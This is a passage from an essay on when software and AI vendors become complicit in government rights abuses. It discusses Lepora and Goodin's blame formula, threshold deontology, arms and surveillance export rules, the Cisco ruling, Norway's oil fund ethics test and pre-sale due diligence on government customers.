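Kutz looks at intentions instead. He says people act together when each intends to do a part in something the group is doing, which he calls a *participatory intention*. On his view, anyone with such an intention is accountable for the wrong the group does, regardless of how much difference their own part made. The toolmaker's engineers fit this description well, because they worked out with officials which facts should push a name up the list and meant to play their part in choosing whom to detain. They are accountable even though a rival's engineers would have done the same. The office software company's staff had no such intention, since they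 only meant to sell office software.

The storage company is a harder case for Kutz. Its managers might know exactly what the recorded calls are for and not care. But because they intend only to rent out disk space, a strict reading of the theory implies that they take no part in the detentions, which is far too lenient.

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough to make a person complicit, even if they neither share the wrongdoer's purposes nor join in the act. They drew on Lepora's experience of emergency medicine in war zones, where aid workers often have to deal with the people causing the emergency.

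Lepora and Goodin require a causal contribution, actual or potential, for complicity. Their later summary, *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), places complicity between two other kinds of involvement. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a principal who bears full responsibility. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as those who pardon a wrong wholly in the past, are less than complicit.

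Replaceability therefore matters again, but it no longer settles the question. Lepora and Goodin grade contributions partly by how essential they are. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, a contribution is essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any closely similar situation. It is potentially essential if some possible ways of committing the wrong required it and others did not. A backup assassin who never fires makes a potentially essential contribution, because the first assassin might have missed. A vendor with three eager rivals still contributes to the wrong, but less than a sole supplier would, because the ministry could have achieved the same result with a rival's help.

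Lepora and Goodin combine the size of the contribution with three other factors. Written out, their formula for blame is:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

*Badness* is how wrong the customer's act is. *Responsibility* depends on whether the vendor acted voluntarily, and on whether it knew, or could and should have known, both that it was contributing and that the act was wrong. *Contribution* covers how central the vendor's part was, how close that part was to the final act, whether the vendor can reverse it, and what role the vendor had in the planning. *Shared purpose* is how far the vendor wants what the customer wants.

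A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but not to blame, because the teller bears no responsibility for the act, and without responsibility the other factors add no blame. A vendor that would rather nobody went to prison can still deserve a good deal of blame, because not sharing its customer's purpose removes only the part of the blame that comes from shared purpose.

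In the formula, badness means how bad the wrong itself is, regardless of how guilty the official is. Lepora and Goodin give the example of Jim, who kills a woman because Sam has threatened to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame, since Jim acted under duress. So a vendor cannot excuse itself by pointing out that the officers who made the arrests were following orders or believed the orders were lawful.

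We can score the three vendors using illustrative numbers. Responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1, and badness and shared purpose run from 0 to 10. Locking up peaceful protesters gets a badness of 8.

| Vendor | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Storage for intercepted calls | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Custom detention tool | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 7.4 |

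Most people would expect this order, but it can easily change with the facts. Suppose the ministry told the toolmaker that the list was for violent fugitives and that a judge would review every name, and the toolmaker made reasonable checks. Its responsibility then falls to 0.4 and its shared purpose to zero, so its blame is 2.6. Suppose also that the storage company's engineers knew what was in the recordings, and that no other company could have held so many. With a responsibility of 1 and a contribution of 0.7, the storage company now scores 5.6, the highest of the three. Its score would rise further if the army also used the calls to choose whom to bomb, an allegation Microsoft faced over an Israeli military unit.

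The office software company's score changes less. Even if the company knows everything, it scores only 0.4, which is higher than the storage company's score only if the storage company had almost no way of finding out what it was storing. Shared purpose has a larger effect. If the office software company's chief executive publicly applauds the detentions, and the company is given a shared purpose score of 5, its blame rises to 2.7, above the storage company's original score. The applause would add the same amount if the ministry were only overcharging for parking permits, because badness isn't included in the shared-purpose half of the formula. A vendor could fix this by scoring shared purpose lower for lesser wrongs.

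So the formula does not measure anything precisely, and a vendor could not credibly report its blame as 2.24. But it is useful for identifying the source of a disagreement. Two directors who disagree about the storage contract may find that they differ only on what the company ought to have known.

The formula is also easiest to abuse when judging what the company ought to have known. Lepora and Goodin do not hold a vendor responsible for what it could not possibly have found out. If a vendor could escape blame by selling into a network it cannot see, the vendors with the least oversight would be the least to blame. Such a vendor should therefore be scored as of the moment it signed. It could tell then that it was giving up any chance of knowing, and it could form a view of what this customer was likely to do.

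The toolmaker may not belong in the table. The summary of Lepora and Goodin's book describes a similar case, in which consultants customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The summary classes the consultants as principals in the wrong along with the regime, whereas a researcher who merely develops a better face recognition algorithm is a contributor and may not be to blame. The difference is whether the vendor has adopted the customer's plan. Engineers who help set the criteria for detaining people have gone a long way towards adopting it.

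Even a high score does not by itself mean that a vendor should refuse. Lepora and Goodin measure blame *pro tanto*, meaning as far as this one consideration goes, and they think contributing to a wrong can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. An aid agency may have to give a warlord some of its food in order to feed anybody. In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to doctors at fertility clinics that push unproven extra treatments. They concluded that a complicit doctor has a case to answer and must make more than a token response, for instance by challenging the practice or reducing their own part in it. A software vendor could respond by setting conditions, narrowing the contract or refusing it.

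A vendor deciding whether to sign faces a different question from a critic judging the decision afterwards. A reviewer of *Complicity and Moral Accountability* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* observes that people who are still deciding whether to help want to know whether helping would be justified, and that hearing they would have an excuse is little use to them. A chief executive who fears being unable to pay staff may have an excuse for signing a contract that the company should still refuse.

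### Limits that hold whatever the consequences

In the earlier example, the careless rival's tool would lead to 15 more wrongful detentions than the vendor's own, so someone who counts only harm would build the vendor's tool. Lepora and Goodin might also permit this, but they would insist that the vendor had done something wrong by building it. Many people think the vendor should not build it.

Glover calls the idea behind this the Solzhenitsyn principle. Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person does not take part in the lie. It may come into the world and even rule it, but without that person's help. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar thought with the story of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if the traveller shoots one. Williams thought it far from obvious that the traveller must accept,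 though he did not say that the traveller must refuse.

Glover has little patience with this view. He thinks people who put clean hands first usually make others bear the consequences, and he suspects that we confuse admiring a person's character with approving of what the person does. His warning is a fair one for a company whose refusals also bring it good publicity. But he admits that Solzhenitsyn's example had effects in Russia that were well worth the risk, though nobody could have calculated them.

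A defender of firm limits can answer that some duties are personal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* uses the example of John's right not to be used without his consent. Each person has a duty not to use John this way, and nobody may break it now to stop others from using him more often later. On this view, the careless rival and the ministry are responsible for the 15 extra detentions. The vendor may have reason to try to prevent them, but not by picking out the detainees itself.

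This is easier to accept for 15 detentions than for 15,000 deaths. An absolutist accepts it for any number, and the red lines that vendors announce are absolutist in form. The encyclopedia describes a more moderate position, *threshold deontology*, in which a duty holds until the consequences of keeping it become dire enough. In its "sliding scale" version, the more serious the wrong, the more must be at stake to justify it. "Threshold" here means the point at which a ban stops applying, not the point at which a vendor should start refusing a customer.

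In practice the moderate and the absolutist will nearly always agree. Michael Moore, a well-known defender of the moderate view, thinks real interrogators almost never face a catastrophe great enough to justify torturing an innocent person. A vendor has another reason to write its few red lines without exceptions, since it usually cannot check whether an emergency is real. An official who knows that the ban on mass surveillance lapses in a catastrophe has a motive to describe the next problem as one. An absolute rule will be wrong in the rare case where the catastrophe is real. That drawback is small for a use such as ranking protesters for detention, where it is hard even to imagine an emergency that would justify it, and larger for weapons that defend a city.

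### Where to draw an arbitrary line

Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) is the best-known attack on the moderate view, which holds that killing one innocent person is wrong when it saves two but permissible when it saves enough. The difficulty is saying how many is enough. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017), a master's thesis that defends the view, presents Anthony Ellis's version of the problem. Terrorists will blow up a plane with 400 passengers unless somebody commits a murder. Let Act 1 be murdering one person to save one, Act 2 murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. The moderate says that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so the answer must change somewhere in between. Thomas Nagel once suggested fifty lives as an example. Ellis thinks nothing could make the threshold fifty rather than forty-nine, because there is no common scale for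 weighing the wrongness of a murder against the number of lives it saves.

Cook answers that the threshold is a range. Up to Act 50, say, the murder is forbidden. Between Act 50 and Act 100 a person may either commit it or refuse, and beyond that the person must commit it. People's considered intuitions set the two ends of the range and grow uncertain between them. A range is more realistic than a single tipping point, but it leaves two edges to explain. Alexander had already said that even if nearly everyone's intuition settled on 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why that should decide the matter. Cook thinks none is necessary because the theory only aims to put common sense in order, a reply that will disappoint anyone who suspects that common sense is wrong.

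Whatever number a vendor picks as its threshold for refusing a customer, critics can object that it is arbitrary. Suppose a company decides to stop serving any police agency that, within a year, draws ten credible reports of using the product for unlawful detentions. Any reason the company gives for choosing ten would support nine or eleven equally well.

A vendor can justify a fixed threshold for refusal without showing that it marks a moral boundary. Many countries let people vote at 18, although judgment develops gradually. Seventeen or nineteen would do about as well, while facts about voters make six and forty absurd. Elections still need one definite age, because officials must be able to apply the rule and a fixed age is harder to bend in favour of whoever is in power. A vendor can argue in the same way. A single report may be a mistake, and a vendor that waits for hundreds has waited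 far too long. It has to choose a number in between, and a sales director will find that number harder to renegotiate if the vendor chose it before knowing which customer would reach it. Ellis and Alexander could accept all this and still rightly deny that ten reports mark a moral boundary, but the vendor claims only that its rule is sensible.

The defence works only if there are good reasons for the range. If one director would stop at the first report and another would tolerate a thousand, settling on ten hides the disagreement. Agreement inside the company doesn't prove much either. A sales department may be unanimous for bad reasons, and Ellis points out that people must be able to judge the morality of their own group.

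A sharp line also exaggerates the difference between cases on either side of it. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* discusses a similar problem with the line that is supposed to separate beings with full moral standing from the rest. It rejects the common reply that such lines are merely vague, and proposes that crossing one should bring only a moderate change, while large differences should depend on how far a being is from the line. This is an argument for vendors to respond by degrees. An agency with seven reports could lose access to new features and have to explain itself, so that the tenth report does not take it straight from good standing to being refused service.

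In one of Alexander's stranger cases, police may torture a terrorist's innocent mother only if at least 100 hostages are at risk. Once the terrorist reveals where one hostage is, 99 remain, so the police apparently have to stop. Cook replies that they should judge the whole course of action by the 100 lives it would save, and not count again after each rescue. A vendor that cut off agencies at ten reports and counted again every week would have a similar problem. It would restore an agency's service when one report proved false, and cut it off again the following month. The Leahy Laws avoid this by making aid harder to resume than to stop.

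In another case, only 99 hostages are in danger, so the police lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb to bring the number to 100. An interior ministry could instead keep a count low by splitting twelve unlawful arrests evenly between two agencies. The vendor can prevent this by counting all arrests made with its product across every agency.

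## Tests that law and investors already use

Governments, courts and investors already have written tests for how much evidence of abuse is too much. Governments apply such tests when they license exports of weapons and spyware, courts apply them when they decide whether a supplier shares the guilt for torture, and Norway's state investment fund has applied them to drop companies that it considered too closely involved in abuses. Small differences in the wording of these tests have changed the outcomes of cases.

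### Arms exports

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, sets two limits on weapons sales. Under Article 6, a government may not approve a transfer if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. This ban applies regardless of the sale's benefits. But buyers rarely disclose such plans, and a government can often avoid learning about them if it doesn't want to know.

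Article 7 applies to exports that Article 6 allows. The exporting government must assess whether the weapons could help someone commit a serious violation of human rights or the laws of war. It then considers ways to reduce the risk, and must refuse if an "overriding risk" remains. States disagree about what "overriding" means. New Zealand said it would read the word as "substantial", while Switzerland and Liechtenstein said they would refuse if the harm was more likely than not. "Overriding" could also mean that the risk must outweigh the sale's contribution to peace and security, in which case a government could find a grave risk and still approve the sale.

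Britain reasoned similarly in 2024. It suspended about 30 export licences for Israel after finding a clear risk that Israel might use the equipment in serious violations of the laws of war. But it exempted F-35 fighter parts that reach Israel through a shared international pool, because it thought disrupting the pool would endanger international peace and security. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, challenged the exemption, partly under the treaty. The High Court dismissed the case in June 2025 without settling what the treaty required, since Parliament had never made it part of domestic law. That left the meaning of "overriding" to the government that wanted to export. A vendor that put the word in its own policy would also be free to decide what it meant, and critics would be right to distrust the vendor.

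The European Union's rule, adopted in 2008, is stricter. A member state must refuse a licence for military equipment if there is a "clear risk" that it "might be used for internal repression", which includes torture, arbitrary detention and summary killings. According to the EU's guidance for licensing officials, the word "might" lowers the burden of proof. Officials need good evidence of the risk, but they don't have to show that the buyer will misuse the particular shipment.

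In August 2013, after Egyptian security forces killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo, EU ministers agreed to suspend licences for equipment that might be used for internal repression. Governments could still sell Egypt equipment they believed it would use for other purposes. France later told Amnesty International that it had approved military equipment only for the fight against terrorism in Sinai. Amnesty reported in 2018 that Egyptian forces had used French armoured vehicles against protesters in Cairo. A vendor that licenses software to an army for one purpose should likewise expect the army to use it for others.

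The EU rule applies the same "clear risk" test to violations of the laws of war, and Britain copied it. The Campaign Against Arms Trade sued the British government over arms sales to Saudi Arabia, whose coalition was bombing Yemen. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted unlawfully because it had not tried to decide whether earlier Saudi strikes had broken the law. The government reviewed the strikes, concluded in 2020 that any violations were "isolated incidents", and resumed licensing. A second challenge failed in 2023. The rule required officials to examine the customer's record, but they could still conclude that it showed no pattern of violations.

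In February 2024 an appeals court in The Hague found a clear risk in exporting to Israel the same F-35 parts that Britain exempted, and gave the Dutch government seven days to stop. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the judges should not have assessed the risk themselves. It gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence and left the export ban in place meanwhile. The outcome therefore depended on who assessed the risk as well as on what "clear risk" meant.

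### Surveillance exports

Weapons rules cover little of what a software vendor sells. The EU requires an export licence for the surveillance products on its control list. Since 2021 it has also had a catch-all rule for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", meaning products specially designed to covertly monitor people through their data. An exporter needs a licence for these if the authorities tell it that the items are or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If the exporter is "aware" from its own due diligence that a customer intends such a use, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

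"Aware" is a high standard for a company to apply to its own customer. In 2024 guidance, the European Commission explained that the possibility of misuse alone does not amount to awareness, but that an exporter must still look into the customer and the likely use. Member states can set a lower standard in national law, requiring an exporter to notify the authorities once it has "grounds for suspecting" misuse.

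A list is much easier to enforce, as the case of the German spyware maker FinFisher shows. In 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four of its former managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. Because the software was on the list, the prosecutors had to prove that the managers had exported it without permission, but not what they knew about Turkey's plans for it.

The catch-all rule probably does not cover a general-purpose AI model, even if an analyst uses it to read intercepted messages, because nobody specially designed the model for covert surveillance. Its vendor therefore can't rely on the licensing office to decide whether to refuse a government customer.

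### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations appointed the Harvard professor John Ruggie in 2005 to work out what companies owe people whose rights their business affects. The result was the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles do not legally bind companies, but they cover every kind of product and customer.

A company's duties depend on how it is involved in harm. It may *cause* harm by its own acts, *contribute* to harm by helping or encouraging someone else, or have its products *directly linked* to harm through a business relationship. A company that causes or contributes to harm must stop doing so and help repair the damage. A company linked to harm only through its product should try to prevent or reduce the harm, but does not have to provide the remedy itself.

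In the earlier example of the interior ministry that locks up protesters, the maker of the custom detention tool clearly contributes to the harm, while the office software company is at most linked to it. The company that stores the intercepted calls could belong in either group. Ruggie, commenting on a similar debate about banks in 2017, described contribution and linkage as a continuum. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it could or should have known, and how good its countermeasures were. A storage company could therefore start out linked and become a contributor by ignoring what it learns.

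The Principles measure severity by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people suffer it) and whether the harm can be repaired. If a faulty program stops 50,000 pensions for a month, the scope is large, but the ministry can pay the arrears. If the police torture three people to death, the scope is small, but nothing can repair the harm. There is no formula for combining the three measures, and harm can be severe on one of them alone.

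A company is supposed to carry out *human rights due diligence*, a process for finding, preventing and reporting harm to people's rights connected with its business. If it finds harm, it should use its *leverage*, its ability to change what the customer does, for example through conditions, design or the threat of leaving. If it has too little leverage, it should look for more, perhaps by acting with other suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after taking account of any harm that leaving would do to people's rights. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company has to see improvement.

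This advice is nearly the opposite of the replaceability argument, that a vendor may as well stay if rivals are eager to replace it. Such a vendor has little leverage because the ministry can ignore its complaints and switch, and under the Principles that is a reason to consider leaving. The Principles' advice is better for a vendor that has justified a contract by its good influence on the customer, because that vendor should be able to show some influence.

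These tests are much less helpful about when to leave. They set no deadline and no level of proof, and a company may stay in a relationship it considers crucial while abuses continue, as long as it can show continuing efforts to reduce them and accepts the consequences of staying. A vendor could meet with a ministry about its detainees for years and claim to be using its leverage. To prevent this, the vendor would have to decide at the start what change it expects and by when.

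### Cisco and the American courts

Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the American networking company Cisco in 2011, alleging that it had designed surveillance technology that helped the Chinese authorities identify, detain and torture them. Cisco denied the allegations. In a 2008 presentation, the company claimed that its products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web, according to Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*. Other presentations described that material as a "threat".

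The plaintiffs relied on two federal laws. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives federal courts jurisdiction over foreigners' claims about violations of international law, and the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets victims sue individual torturers. An appeals court let much of the case proceed in 2023, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three on 23 June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), the justices ruled that judges may not add new grounds for suing under the 1789 law, and that victims can't use the 1991 law against someone who only aided and abetted torture.

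In 2004 the Supreme Court suggested that a few human rights claims might be possible under the Alien Tort Statute. In the Cisco ruling, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that "this class is a null set." Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the court had shut out "virtually every future litigant" with such a claim. The decision also affects people suing officials. Wang notes in *U.S. Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Narrows Human Rights Litigation Options* that a survivor of the Tiananmen Square massacre used the same two statutes in 2000 to sue the former Chinese premier Li Peng in New York.

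The court did not find that Cisco had behaved acceptably. No trial tested the allegations, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* criticizes the ruling for ending any effective examination of them under federal law. The majority suggested that the political branches or international bodies might provide redress, and Congress could still pass a law allowing such suits. The ruling interpreted two federal statutes, so it did not decide what a seller might owe under state law or in another country's courts.

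The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026) also left open whether a supplier is liable if it merely knows that it is helping with abuses, or only if it wants the abuses to happen. Cisco had asked the justices to decide that question, but they declined to take it up when they accepted the case. Requiring that a supplier want the abuses would excuse nearly all vendors, much as Kutz's theory excuses the storage company.

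### Amesys and Nexa in France

In 2021, France's highest criminal court applied a knowledge test to Lafarge, a cement company that had paid armed groups in Syria to keep its factory running. The court held that a company can be complicit in crimes against humanity if it knows that others are committing or will commit them and that its help makes them easier. The company does not have to share the criminals' aims, and wanting only to stay in business is no defence.

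Two French surveillance companies have faced criminal investigation for complicity. Amesys sold Eagle, a system for monitoring internet traffic, to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. When Gaddafi lost Tripoli in 2011, journalists entered a monitoring centre that had used Eagle, and two human rights groups filed a complaint in Paris. Nexa Technologies, run by some former Amesys managers, later sold a system called Cerebro to Egypt.

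In 2021 investigating judges placed executives of both companies under formal investigation on suspicion of complicity in torture and, in the Egyptian case, enforced disappearances. French judges can take this step on "serious or consistent" indications of guilt, a much lower standard than conviction requires. An appeal court reportedly set aside the Egyptian charges in 2022 but upheld the Libyan ones.

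These cases should worry executives more than *Cisco* does, because a conviction for complicity in torture can mean prison. But they are of little use as a warning. Formal investigations began ten years after the Libyan complaint, and the evidence was unusually good because the customer's government had fallen. A vendor that waited for this much proof would usually keep selling until the customer lost power.

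### Norway's oil fund

Norway invests its petroleum income through the Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund, which owns shares in more than 7,000 companies. Norges Bank, the central bank, runs it. Until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies the fund should exclude, and the bank made the final decision. For most kinds of misconduct, the council asked whether there was an "unacceptable risk" that a company was contributing to or responsible for serious violations of ethical norms such as human rights.

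The word "risk" makes the test about the future. Past abuses count as evidence of what is likely to happen next, and a company can return to the fund when the grounds for its exclusion disappear. Twenty companies did so between 2015 and 2025, according to *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*, published by the Council on Ethics. In that period the council assessed over 1,000 cases, and the bank excluded 88 companies on its advice.

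The council weighs how serious a violation is against how closely the company is involved. A company can contribute without being legally complicit, by making a violation easier or by encouraging it. A looser connection is enough if the violation is especially grave and foreseeable. In wars, the council asks how much the company's product mattered to the violation, and whether the company supplied something specially adapted to the conflict or only made sporadic contributions. It also wants evidence that a company's safeguards work, such as whistleblowing reports and action plans, because it has found that companies do not always follow their written policies.

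Cognyte, an Israeli company that sells surveillance technology to governments, failed the test in 2022. A year earlier, Meta had removed about 100 accounts that it connected to Cognyte and its customers, and reported that their targets included journalists and politicians. The council noted that several states reported to be Cognyte customers had been accused of extremely serious abuses, and Norges Bank excluded the company that December. The council had to judge whether a company with these products and customers was likely to keep contributing to abuses. It did not need proof, as a criminal court would, that a particular police officer had used Cognyte's software on a particular victim.

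In 2025 the same reasoning began to put much larger companies at risk of exclusion. The fund was already being criticized at home for its Israeli holdings when it excluded Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers Israel had used to demolish Palestinian property. The exclusion drew protests from the United States. IPE reported that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, noted that a UN investigator's report on the occupied Palestinian territories had named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. He also argued that the distinction between military and civilian technology was blurring. In November parliament voted to suspend the ethics rules pending a review.

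The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keep the "unacceptable risk" wording, but the council may no longer recommend excluding companies, which was the main penalty for failing the test. Instead, the council sends the bank unpublished risk assessments, and the bank decides whether to talk to the company, vote against its management or sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate.

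There is a serious case for the suspension, because Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon make up a large part of the world's stock market, and a fund that sold all three would be taking a big risk with the savings of present and future Norwegians. Their links to any one army are also a tiny part of what they do. But the council's test already took account of how close and how important a company's contribution was, so it might have cleared them on the merits. *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warned that the suspension signals to large companies that they are effectively safe from divestment, whatever they do. The timing supports this criticism, because Norway could have written an exception for very large companies at any time but suspended the rules only when it could see which companies might need one.

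A review committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of the central bank, reported on 15 October 2026. It proposed that the bank normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that fails, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The council would still assess risks independently, but the bank would decide how to respond. This would make exclusion slower and bring the fund closer to the UN Principles, which it had never adopted as its threshold for exclusion.

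Other proposals would protect big technology companies more directly. In the opinion piece *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* ("Are we rewarding the bully in the White House?"), Schjerva (2026) criticises two that would require the bank to consider whether an exclusion would leave the fund less broadly invested and whether the company's home country might retaliate. Schjerva calls the result "too big to exclude". The larger a company and the more aggressive its government, the safer it would be, and the threat of retaliation might be enough even if no one carried it out. A vendor faces a similar temptation to make an exception for its largest government customer.

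The committee also proposed that selling generic products should not normally be grounds for exclusion, even if a customer uses them for gross violations. This rule works for word processors, but it works badly for cloud storage that holds a whole population's phone calls, or for a general-purpose AI model that can identify protest organisers under the standard licence. Both products are generic, yet either can matter more to the abuse than a custom tool. It is better for vendors to ask the council's older question of how much the product mattered to the violation.

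None of these proposals is in force, and the government will consult on the report before it makes its own proposal. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that most of the immediate anger in Norway was about another proposal, to allow investment in some makers of nuclear weapons.

### How much proof each test demands

The standard of proof is usually higher when failing a test has worse consequences for the accused. French judges need strong evidence before they send an executive to prison. Norway could act on a risk because no company has a right to the fund's money, just as the United States can withhold aid from a police unit on "credible information" under the Leahy Laws. A vendor that declines a new contract is in a similar position, since a ministry ordinarily has no right to its software. The vendor can reasonably refuse on evidence too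 weak for a criminal conviction, though it should want better evidence before cutting off a system that people already depend on.

The table orders the tests roughly from those that require the most proof to those that require the least. The last column applies each test to the earlier example, in which riot police who face credible reports of torturing detainees want face search. The arms rules do not cover such software, so the table applies them by analogy.

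| Test | What the decision-maker must find | Are the torture reports enough? |
|---|---|---|
| French criminal complicity | Proof that the seller knew of the crimes and knew it was helping | No, though they help show what the seller knew |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | Knowledge that the buyer would use the goods in atrocities | No |
| EU surveillance rule, exporter's duty to notify | Awareness that the customer intends repression or serious abuse | Not alone, but the exporter must look further |
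| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | An "overriding" risk after safeguards | Depends on how the government reads "overriding" |
| EU arms rule | A "clear risk" that the buyer might use the goods for repression | Probably |
| Norway's oil fund, before the suspension | An "unacceptable risk" that the company contributes to serious abuse | Probably, if the product matters to the abuse |
| UN Guiding Principles | Actual or potential harm connected with the product | Yes, to require investigation and leverage, but not automatically to require leaving |
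| US Alien Tort Statute after *Cisco* | No amount of proof is enough, because victims cannot bring the claim | No |

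## Assessing a government before signing

In the riot police example, newspapers had already reported the evidence of torture. A vendor usually has to look for such evidence itself, and the best time to do so is before signing.

The US State Department published a guide to this kind of review on 30 September 2020, after two years of work. It applies the UN Guiding Principles to American companies that sell products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments, or to private buyers close to them. The guidance is voluntary, as one official told an industry committee while the department was revising its draft (*Commerce Delays on Tech Controls Frustrate Industry*, Communications Daily, 2019). It does not cover sales to American agencies, though a vendor could ask the same questions about them.

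### From the product to the decision

The vendor starts with what the product can do, whatever its designers intended. According to *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, one question is whether a customer could use the product without modification to collect sensitive data about identifiable people or to draw sensitive conclusions about them. A customer could use a general-purpose AI model this way, and arguably payroll software too. The AI model probably falls outside the EU's export rule, which covers products specially designed for surveillance. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank in Washington, objected that "surveillance" describes how somebody uses a product more than the product itself. That is true, and it is a good reason for the vendor to ask about the user as well.

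The department treats likely use by anyone other than the named customer as a *red flag*, meaning information that calls for a closer look. A vendor can ask who will hold accounts, which agencies share the database, and whether a contractor or reseller will handle any of the work. It could learn from the answers that, for example, the border guard plans to run face searches for the riot police.

Lawyers then compare the country's surveillance laws with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Red flags include secret or vague laws on intercepting messages, a lack of independent judges to oversee interception, and a requirement to store data inside the country. Some are very common. Australia requires its national health records to stay in the country, and another red flag, "ongoing conflict in the region", would apply to Poland because it borders Ukraine. Under the guidance, vendors also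 check how fully a government carries out its own oversight laws, which is probably more revealing, because even under a good statute, a court that has never rejected a wiretap application offers little protection.

The vendor should next check the agency's own record. The department suggests reading news reports and its annual Country Reports on Human Rights Practices, and contacting US embassies and human rights groups. The Country Reports have since become less useful. The edition covering 2024 has no dedicated discussion of privacy, fair trials or freedom of assembly, according to the Congressional Research Service, and those are the rights that surveillance software threatens most. The department said it had streamlined the reports to follow the underlying law more closely. Some human rights organisations objected that a country's assessment now depended on its relations with the Trump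 administration. A vendor using the 2020 guidance today should rely more on other sources.

ITIF also argued that many companies cannot properly judge whether a foreign agency would likely abuse a product, and that the department should help them more. EFF (2019), a digital rights group, called the draft "an excellent template" and urged the department to take strong steps to encourage companies. ITIF's point is fair for a firm of Chef's size selling server software, but it is a poor excuse for a company selling phone interception, because a vendor that can't find out how its customer treats prisoners or journalists can still decline the sale.

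If the vendor wants to go ahead, it can change the product or the contract to make abuse harder. It can remove some features, run the service from its own cloud instead of installing it on the ministry's machines, and issue licence keys that expire. The contract can let the vendor end service if it finds evidence of misuse "in its sole discretion". The department's draft had suggested a "kill switch" for deactivating products remotely, but officials deleted it after industry comments. The final guidance still recommends disabling a product remotely while the vendor investigates a credible and significant complaint, which is hard to do unless the product was built to allow it.

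The vendor finally has to sell, sell with conditions or refuse. In *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles for transactions* (2020), the US Department of State advises companies to reconsider a deal if they find "a risk that the end-user will likely misuse the product". This wording leaves unclear how high the risk must be, since "a risk" could mean a small chance and "likely" suggests a large one. No single red flag decides the question, and the guidance doesn't set a number of flags that would. This leaves room for judgment, but it also lets a vendor that wants the sale explain away each flag.

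A stricter method is to ask whether a condition would remove each red flag. Named accounts and expiring keys may keep the riot police from using the border guard's system. But no contract can give a country independent judges, or make it safe to give a unit that tortures detainees a tool for finding people. The vendor should therefore refuse to sell face search to the riot police. It can sell the payroll software and the queue forecasts. It might also sell the analysis office a general-purpose model, but only if the vendor or an auditor it trusts can read the logs.

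### What country ratings measure

This kind of review takes time and depends heavily on judgment, so a vendor may prefer to start with a published score. Freedom House, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, scores countries every year out of 100, based on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties worth up to four points each. It also converts the points into two ratings from 1 (most free) to 7 and labels each country Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

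V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts about each aspect of a country's politics and uses a statistical model to combine their answers. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the quality of elections, the protection of civil liberties, and how far courts and the legislature constrain the government. V-Dem publishes a margin of uncertainty with its scores and recalculates earlier years in each new edition. If a country scores just above a vendor's cut-off, the next year's edition may therefore revise that score to below it.

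Both organisations publish their scores for a calendar year early in the next one. For example, Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, and Freedom House's annual report on that year came out in February 2022. Vendors could learn of the coup without the report, but the same delay applies when a government replaces its judges one at a time, which fewer people outside the country notice.

A national score also gives little information about any one agency. One of Freedom House's 25 questions is whether people can discuss politics without fear of surveillance or retribution. If a police force starts monitoring its critics' phones, the country might lose all four points for that question and still count as Free. Its scores for press freedom or the courts might also drop, but they would not identify the police force. The Global Index on Responsible AI by Adeleke and colleagues is more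 relevant to a vendor because it measures how governments buy AI and whether they disclose the algorithms they use, but it also scores countries rather than individual agencies.

### Wenar's cut-off for oil

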